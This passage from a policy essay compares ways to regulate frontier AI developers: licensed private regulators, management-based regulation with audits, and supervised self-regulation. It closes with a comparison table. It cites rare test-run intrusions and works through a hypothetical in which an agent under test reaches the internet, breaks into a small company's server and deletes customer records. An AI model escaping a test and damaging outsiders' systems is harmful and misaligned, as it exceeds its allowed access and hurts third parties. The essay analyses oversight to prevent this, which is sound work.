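3. Each AI company must hire one of them and follow its technical requirements.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the result, and revokes the license of any that don't.

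Competition among private regulators is supposed to produce better and cheaper ways to test AI, which investors would fund because there would be a market for them. But private regulators, like the evaluators in the FRONTIER Act, might compete by being lenient. Hadfield replies that a private regulator would lose all its customers if it lost its license.

That threat works only if the government can tell when a regulator has failed. Thomas objects that officials would have to run their own tests to find out, which would duplicate the private regulators' work. Nguyen and colleagues add that a certificate can go out of date when the system changes. Rare failures are especially hard to measure. Anthropic's first three intrusions involved six of 141,006 test runs. If such failures were independent, an inspector who examined 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of finding none.

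### One accident under three designs

Suppose a frontier developer is testing an unreleased agent on hacking exercises that a contractor built. The monitoring software reports that the agent has reached the internet, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Two weeks later, the agent enters a small company's server and deletes customer records. The company assumes one of its own employees made a mistake.

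Coglianese and Crum want management-based regulation to cover every stage, including training and testing, so it could catch the problem before the test. A good plan would name the person who must stop the test after an alarm and require someone to check the network connection. An auditor could notice if either was missing. If the plan included both steps, the regulator could punish the developer for ignoring them, and the record of the alarm would be strong evidence. But a hurried audit of a vague plan would miss the danger.

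Supervised self-regulation could do more about the contractor. If the same setup had already failed at another member, the industry body could warn everyone and write a single rule for all hacking tests. Thomas's proposal, however, uses the example of a company that wants to release a model after a worrying result on a biological test. Rules that covered only releases would miss this accident, because the developer wasn't releasing anything. If the rules also covered internal tests, the body could fine the developer or suspend its testing.

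A licensed private regulator would have to meet a target set by the government, such as agents never entering outsiders' systems during tests. To meet it, the regulator might require live monitoring and refuse to approve a developer that ignored alarms. Without that monitoring, it might miss a break-in among thousands of uneventful tests. If the government learned of the break-in, the developer could face a penalty and the regulator could lose its license.

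The small company gets nothing automatically under any of these designs. It needs a rule that makes the developer search its records and tell victims what it finds, and then a court that can award damages.

### How the designs compare

Companies and governments should both write the rules, but they should decide different things. Government has to decide how much risk the public must accept, which companies the rules cover and what the penalties are for breaking them, because companies gain from lenient answers to all three. People who build and test agents should help write the technical requirements and keep them current.

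Management-based regulation with mandatory outside audits looks like the best place to start, since frontier developers already write safety frameworks and some laws require them. Supervised self-regulation could improve on it by setting common tests, but it needs an act of Congress and a capable agency. Licensed private regulators make the most sense for reliably measurable hazards, such as unauthorized payments.

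| Design | Covers the firms that matter? | Changes what they do? | Independent check? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led rules alone | Only firms that join | Mostly where care also serves the firm | Only if members agree to one | Bad publicity or expulsion |
| Detailed government standards | Every firm the law names | Yes, while the standards stay current | Yes, if the agency has enough experts | Fines or a blocked release |
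| Existing law and lawsuits | Nearly everyone | Less when victims can't sue or firms can't pay | Only in court, after harm | Damages, up to what the firm can pay |
| Management-based regulation | Every firm the law names | Yes, unless plans become paperwork | Yes, by regulators or auditors | Fines or stricter supervision |
| Supervised self-regulation | Yes, if membership is compulsory | Probably, if the agency is willing to step in | Yes, by the industry body and the agency | Fines, suspension or a ban |
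| Licensed private regulators | Every firm the law names | Only where someone can measure the result | Yes, but the firm chooses its regulator | Penalties for the firm, loss of license for its regulator |
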